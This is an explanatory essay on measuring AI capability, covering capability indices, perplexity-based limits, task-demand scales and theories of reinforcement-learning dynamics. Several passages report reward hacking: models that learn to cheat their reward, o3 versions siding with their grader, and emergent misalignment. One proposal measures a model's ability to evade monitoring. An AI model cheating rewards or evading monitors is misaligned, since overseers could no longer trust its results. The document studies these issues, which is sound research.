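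The ECI has no human reference score, so a model's score does not show whether it could do a person's job. Epoch AI has tested this separately with its Automation Reports, a collection of tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to find the relevant background and use tools, and evaluators judge the work by the standard they expect of human colleagues.

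In February 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho tried to hand over his work to AI, which failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were meeting 65% of the marking criteria on average in the larger collection. None of the six models Hong tested in November met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models in the index.

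A score of 65% does not mean a model can do 65% of the job. A chart with the right data but the wrong labels might meet most of the criteria and still be unfit to publish, though it might also save a designer half a day. The standard is one research organisation's, and many capable people in other jobs would presumably fail to meet it too.

Still, the result shows that a lead on the index implies little about performance at work. Hong, Burnham and Bye suggest several reasons. Benchmark designers usually want to separate new models from old ones rather than compare models with people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and model developers sometimes train for the tests.

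### Perplexity as a rival yardstick

It is possible to measure models without benchmarks by looking at how well they predict text. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the model's average pre-training penalty (−log of the probability it gave to the right token) on text that the developer kept out of training, and

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Measuring perplexity requires no hard tasks, human timings or harness. Developers usually measure it after pre-training and before reinforcement learning.

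*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should adopt perplexity as a shared measure and gives OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to those figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

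OpenAI's loss figures and the ECI show progress speeding up at different times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from a lower loss for the larger GPT-4.5. Yet the ECI began rising nearly twice as fast during that period. In 2026, when the loss began to fall quickly, the best ECI scores kept rising at about the same rate as before, at least until September. Mowshowitz attributes OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to training after pre-training, which the loss does not reflect. That fits the timing of reasoning models well, but it does not explain why such a large improvement in pre-training had so little effect on how fast the ECI rose.

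The sharp bend in the curve may also be partly an artefact. OpenAI measured the loss on a small collection drawn from its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has raised the concern that newer models may have trained on more code. Ivanov's results in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* ease this concern somewhat. He calculated the perplexity of openly available models on code, web text and miscellaneous data, and the three sets of results correlated strongly.

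### A limit based on perplexity

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits defined by perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman developed this into a proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. They called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

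Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three objections to using it as a limit. The first is that it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

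| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss barely changed while the score rose by 22 points, which is about a year and a half of progress at 15 points a year. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

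GPT-4.5 is the hardest case for the proposal. A limit only has to separate models above a line from models below it, so the scale must rank models in the right order, but the spacing between them doesn't matter. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could change the loss by adjusting how they train or test a model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but it would assign a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, and its perplexity would be infinite because −log 0 is infinite. An auditor would notice this trick at once but might miss subtler ones. Losses from different companies are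 also not directly comparable, because each company measures them on its own code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only the slopes.

The third objection is that limiting pre-training would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models capable. A model that learns to maximise a reward can learn to cheat, and developers cannot yet reliably prevent this.

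Ivanov's study gives a rough idea of how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He used a linear regression to predict the ECI scores of 19 open reasoning models from their perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result applies neatly to those companies, and it may well not, since they would respond to a cap by moving staff and computing power to the methods still open to them.

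Larsen and colleagues worry that researchers would keep finding better pre-training methods during a limit, and that once it ended, a company could use them all at once and return to something close to the original trend. They still support the proposal because they think a delay is worth having and developers could improve the standard later.

Perplexity also has the problem of scale. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero, but nobody knows how low the loss can go. Pachocki lists this unknown floor among the weaknesses of his own proposal. Suppose the loss falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The developer has removed half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but about an eighth if it is close to zero. Nobody knows which abilities appear at which loss either. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted where on OpenAI's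 chart each ability would fall.

Kaplan would rather combine three measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic has offered to share data with OpenAI and other developers so that they can agree on such measures. A rule that used all three would be harder to game than a limit on perplexity, but the companies would have to decide what to do when only one measure crossed its limit.

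## Predicting performance on tasks not yet tried

If a new model scores five points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a company can expect better results overall, but it cannot tell which of its own tasks the model will now manage. To predict that, it needs a map of the directions in which generalising is easy, which Ruthenis thought was missing.

Such a map is useful only if it predicts where a model will succeed on a family of tasks that wasn't used to make the map, before anyone runs the test. It must also predict better than the simplest forecast, that the model will get its average score on every task.

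Suppose a model usually passes 60% of tasks, and then passes 60 of 100 new ones. One forecaster gave every task a 60% chance, which matched the average but did not show which tasks to give the model. Another gave half the tasks a 90% chance and the other half 30%, and the model passed 45 of the first group and 15 of the second. A common way to score such forecasts is to average (probability − result)², where the result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and a lower score is better. The first forecaster scores 0.24 and the second 0.15.

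*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) comes close to this test, with languages in place of families of tasks. It held out one language at a time and predicted models' scores in it from the language's features and the model's size. Predictions of a language's difficulty for models in general were off by only 3.2 percentage points. For a particular model in a particular language, the typical error was about 6 points, but some errors were much larger. Apertus-70B scored 23% in English, where the prediction was 75%.

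The language features accounted for 92% of the variation between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how individual models performed on individual languages. The features were therefore good predictors of the difficulty all models share, but poor predictors of a particular model's weaknesses, which someone needs to know when deciding whether to trust that model with a specific job.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

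Instead of relying on earlier test-takers, as the item-response model does, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate the question itself. (Lexin Zhou, who led this work, is not the Zhou of the RASP-L experiments.)

They wrote 18 rating scales, each for one kind of demand a task makes. Eleven scales cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality and volume. Atypicality is how unlikely the task is to have appeared online or in textbooks and tests. Volume grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to do the task.

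A rating of 0 means that the task makes no demand of that kind. A written description with three examples defines each level from 0 to "5+". In the Sally–Anne test, for instance, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Predicting where Sally will look requires keeping track of her false belief. Zhou and colleagues suggest rating the test 4 for modelling minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

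Benchmarks are often made harder by putting more work into each question, and the volume scale accounts for this. If a worksheet of ten easy sums counts as correct only when every answer is right, a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will complete only about 60% of such worksheets, although the arithmetic is no harder. A nineteenth number, unguessability, accounts for questions made easier by offering answers to choose from. It is the chance that a guess is wrong, so a question with four options gets 75%.

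GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the scales, producing almost 290,000 ratings. To check them, five people rated a sample and then settled their differences. Their agreed ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale. That is good agreement, but both sets of ratings could contain the same mistakes about what makes a task hard for an AI, as human ratings of exam questions often do. Zhou and colleagues accept that there are no true levels to compare with, and treat successful prediction as a further check on the scales.

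### From ratings to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale by plotting its success rate against the questions' ratings on that scale. They leave out every question that rates higher on another scale, so that a failure on a chemistry question is less likely to come from difficult logic. Then they fit a logistic curve and find the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

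About 3,800 questions remained on the natural sciences scale for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The model answered 62% correctly, and its curve crossed 50% at level 4.3, which is its ability score. If the testers repeated each level 5 question 500 times, the model's average would drop below 40%, but its ability score would stay at 4.3.

Measured ability depends more on the choice of questions than this example suggests, because the example repeats identical questions. New questions with the same rating could be harder for Llama, which would move the curve. The sample also includes questions that make two equally high demands. A model that is weak at logic will fail some level 4 chemistry questions because they also need level 4 logic, and it will look worse at chemistry than it is.

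An ability profile is the list of all 18 results. A worked example with invented numbers shows how an evaluator might use one. The task is to read the rules of a new board game and find a move that wins within two turns.

| Scale | Demand of the task | Ability of the model | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 3 | 4.5 | +1.5 |
| Logical reasoning | 4 | 4.2 | +0.2 |
| Spatial reasoning | 4 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
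| Knowledge of natural sciences | 0 | 4.3 | +4.3 |
| Atypicality | 5 | 4.8 | −0.2 |

The model will probably fail, and the likely reason is spatial reasoning. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a shortfall of 1.5 levels means an 18% chance of success even if nothing else goes wrong. Unlike an overall average, the profile shows this likely cause and suggests a remedy. If the evaluator lists the pieces by their coordinates, the spatial demand falls to 2. The model could then succeed or fail, depending mainly on logic and on how it copes with an unusual task.

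### How well the ratings predict

To forecast performance, Zhou and colleagues recommend an "assessor", a small statistical model that takes the 19 numbers for a question and estimates the chance that a particular AI system will answer it correctly. Each system gets its own assessor, trained only on that system's results. For 15 language models, they compared these assessors with two other kinds of predictor. One kind uses embeddings, which represent the question's text as a list of numbers, and the other is a language model fine-tuned to predict success.

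On questions similar to those in the assessors' training data, the demand ratings separated successes from failures about as well as the best rival. They were also considerably better calibrated, so events given a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. On tasks and whole benchmarks that the assessors had not seen, the ratings gave substantially better predictions than the best rival, and much better ones than the model's average score. This is probably because a rival that works from the text can pick up accidental features of one benchmark, such as its typical wording, that don't help on the next. No other method in this area has come as close to the standard above.

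However, the benchmarks that were new to the assessor may not have been new to the AI systems. The atypicality rating, which is meant to account for this, is GPT-4o's estimate of how unusual a task is in general, so an invented board game gets the same high rating for every system, including one trained on thousands of similar games. The assessor can learn that a system generally performs well on unusual tasks, but not which unusual tasks its developer covered. The results on unseen languages show how badly predictions can go wrong when the features describe the task but include little information about the model.

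A contest could answer this objection. The organisers would write a new benchmark after the release of a dozen models, publish every assessor's forecasts, and only then run the models. The assessors would have to predict which models do better or worse on which tasks than each model's average score and each task's difficulty would suggest.

The scales have two further problems as a test of generality. First, the ability closest to what Ruthenis means by general intelligence is "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction", which includes building new concepts. In the benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues rated, this scale overlapped most with the others, and both of the correlations above 0.8 involved it. Few questions demanded new concepts and little else, so a high score could come largely from good logic. Second, the questions date from 2024. The leading models of December 2026 probably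 answer so many of the hardest correctly that their curves never fall to 50%, in which case estimates of their abilities would be extrapolations. New questions at levels 6 and 7 would fix that without changing the scale.

Later researchers have mostly put the ratings to practical use. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales, leaving out atypicality and volume, to choose small sets of questions that can stand in for an expensive full benchmark. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) feeds the ratings to assessors that estimate the risk of failure before a model starts to answer, and studies when these estimates are reliable.

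A language model can also make the forecast. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), a model reads a description of an experiment with the results removed, sometimes searches for related papers, and predicts the score on a scale from 0 to 100. Models are less dependable when they forecast their own results. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested several models on tables of data, where each task was to predict one column from the others. GPT-4o, the strongest, could predict to some extent which tasks it would do well on, but the weaker models' forecasts were barely related to their results. Performance also varied widely between tasks drawn from the same table, so even the average for one table was a poor guide to performance on another of its columns.

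### Forecasting what training will favour

Ratings of tasks don't account for how a model acquired its abilities. With a theory of training, researchers might be able to predict which strategies a model will learn, and so what it is likely to do in situations its developers never tested. Emergent misalignment, where training on insecure code changed a model's general character, surprised experts because they had no such theory.

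Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition. This is a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. A trait could be a habit of checking answers or of thinking about what the grader wants. The team reports that the framework held up in tests across several training set-ups and models. The framework also predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

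A simpler equation from evolutionary biology shows how a trait can spread. Let p be the share of a model's attempts that have the trait, R₁ their average reward, and R₀ the average reward of the rest. The replicator equation is

rate of change of p = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

Suppose 1% of attempts have the trait and earn an average reward of 0.6, while the rest earn 0.5. The odds of the trait grow by about 10% per unit of training time, so after 46 units half of all attempts have it. If the other attempts improve to 0.6 before then, the growth stops. A useful trait can therefore fail to become common because the model first learns to do equally well without it.

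*Physics of RL*, an earlier post on Apollo's question, builds a toy model along these lines. It compares attempts in which an AI reasons about how to get reward with attempts that use "local" skills, which work in one environment. Both kinds of attempt improve with practice, and the skills can transfer between environments.

Variety in training environments matters because practice in one environment can improve performance in another. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training attempts. Suppose also that a local trick improves only with practice in its own environment, while for a general strategy, an attempt in any other environment helps half as much as an attempt in the environment being tested.

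| Environments | Attempts in each | Useful practice for a local trick | Useful practice for the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 5,005 |

When the developer spreads the budget more thinly, each local trick gets 99% less practice, while the general strategy gets almost as much as before. This would also help explain why varied training data worked so well in the experiments on small transformers.

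In the toy model, reward-seeking can prevail even if it is very rare at first, provided the environments are varied enough. The number of environments required follows a power law, so each tenfold drop in the starting frequency multiplies it by the same factor. This result depends on the strong assumptions that reward-seeking brings some advantage on average, that it transfers at least as well as the local skills, and that getting better at a task by one route does not help with the other. One reader objected that reward-seeking might depend on local skill, since a model that knows what the grader rewards still has to be able to produce it. In that case, improving the local skill alone could be the easier solution.

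The same reader pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. So greater variety could make a model generally more capable, better at pleasing graders, or both. To find out which, a developer would have to measure how common each habit is at the start, how much reward it brings and how well it transfers.

There is some evidence that theories of this kind can make correct predictions in small settings. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) derives that agents should learn simple strategies that leave a lot of reward uncollected before complex ones that collect more. The researchers trained agents in a gridworld, a simple environment made of squares, and saw them learn in this order, in sudden steps. Whenever the shortfall in reward dropped sharply, their measure of the strategy's complexity rose.

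*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that a single direction of change in the weights accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. Change along this direction was nearly linear, so the researchers could extrapolate from early in training and keep more than 96% of the final performance with up to 2.5 times less training. This method predicts where a training run will end, but not how well the finished model will do on an unfamiliar kind of task.

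A recent failure to replicate shows how easily a theory of training can go untested. In July 2026, Apollo and OpenAI reported that later versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run sided more with their grader than earlier versions did. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, and did not find the effect. Perhaps Olmo's training was less varied, or perhaps reward-seeking was too rare at the start. Either explanation would fit the toy model, but nobody had measured the variety of training or the initial rate of reward-seeking beforehand and predicted the result.

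The deeper difficulty is that the toy model assumes how skills transfer. In its simulations, each environment is a point in an abstract space, and skills transfer better between points that are closer together. Nobody knows how to measure the distance between tasks for a real model. *Physics of RL* proposes experiments that could begin to replace the assumption with data. Researchers would train a language model on single environments, measure how far each habit and skill transfers to the others, and check whether those measurements predict what happens when they train on many environments together. If the measurements also predicted the model's success in environments left out of both stages, and did so better than its average score does, the theory would supply some of the distances between tasks that the simulations now assume.

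### Looking for search inside a network

Ruthenis doubts that any test of behaviour can distinguish a weak AGI from an advanced pre-AGI system, so he hopes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can do so. He wants researchers to define general intelligence formally and then "search for search in our models". Search here means considering possible actions, predicting their results and choosing between them.

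Researchers have found some planning in networks that nobody programmed to plan. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the chess network Leela Chess Zero without the search program that normally runs on top of it. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal signals. In positions with a single best line, the probe identified the best move two turns ahead 92% of the time. A probe can't show whether the network uses this information, so they also disrupted the signals and found that the network relied on the ones for the squares of future moves.

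Anthropic reported something similar in a language model in 2025. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, a pattern for the word "rabbit" was active inside it. When the researchers suppressed the pattern, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) put agents in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape where they have to explore, remember where food grows and stay alive. The agents were recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, and they were "model-free", meaning they had no built-in component for predicting the consequences of actions. They still developed implicit planning, along with organised exploration and a memory for food patches, much as foraging insects and rodents do. The researchers needed analysis tools from neuroscience to detect these behaviours,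 because the agents' total reward did not reveal them.

Finding search in a network would not show that it has general intelligence. Deep Blue did little except search, and it was useless outside chess. Leela's look-ahead is also about chess, and Haiku's plan covered one line of verse. None of this required the systems to form new concepts, which is central to Ruthenis's definition. Failing to find search would not rule out general intelligence either, because the tools might have missed it. A language model might also search in the intermediate steps it writes out or in a program it runs, and researchers would not find that search by studying a single pass through the network.

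A better sign of generality would be one mechanism that a model uses for many unrelated problems, including problems built on concepts new to it. Researchers could look for a mechanism shared by tasks such as route planning and chess, switch it off, and give the model an invented board game. If the model could still recite facts and recognise familiar positions but could no longer learn the game, the mechanism would have something like the function Ruthenis has in mind.

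Even then, nobody could be sure that the mechanism amounts to general intelligence, because there is no agreed formal definition to compare it with. A doctor can check a new blood test against patients known to have a disease, but researchers have no AI system that everybody accepts as a weak AGI against which to calibrate a detector. People are the accepted case of general intelligence, but researchers cannot yet trace the workings of a human brain in comparable detail.

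Researchers could start with small networks. One team would train some networks to add by a method that extends to longer numbers and others by a method that does not. A second team would try to tell them apart using only their internal signals, and would record its answers before anyone tested the networks on longer sums. If researchers could later apply the same tools to the internal signals of several large models with similar average scores, and correctly predict which would learn a new family of games, evaluators would have good reason to trust the tools even before agreeing on what to call the property they detect.
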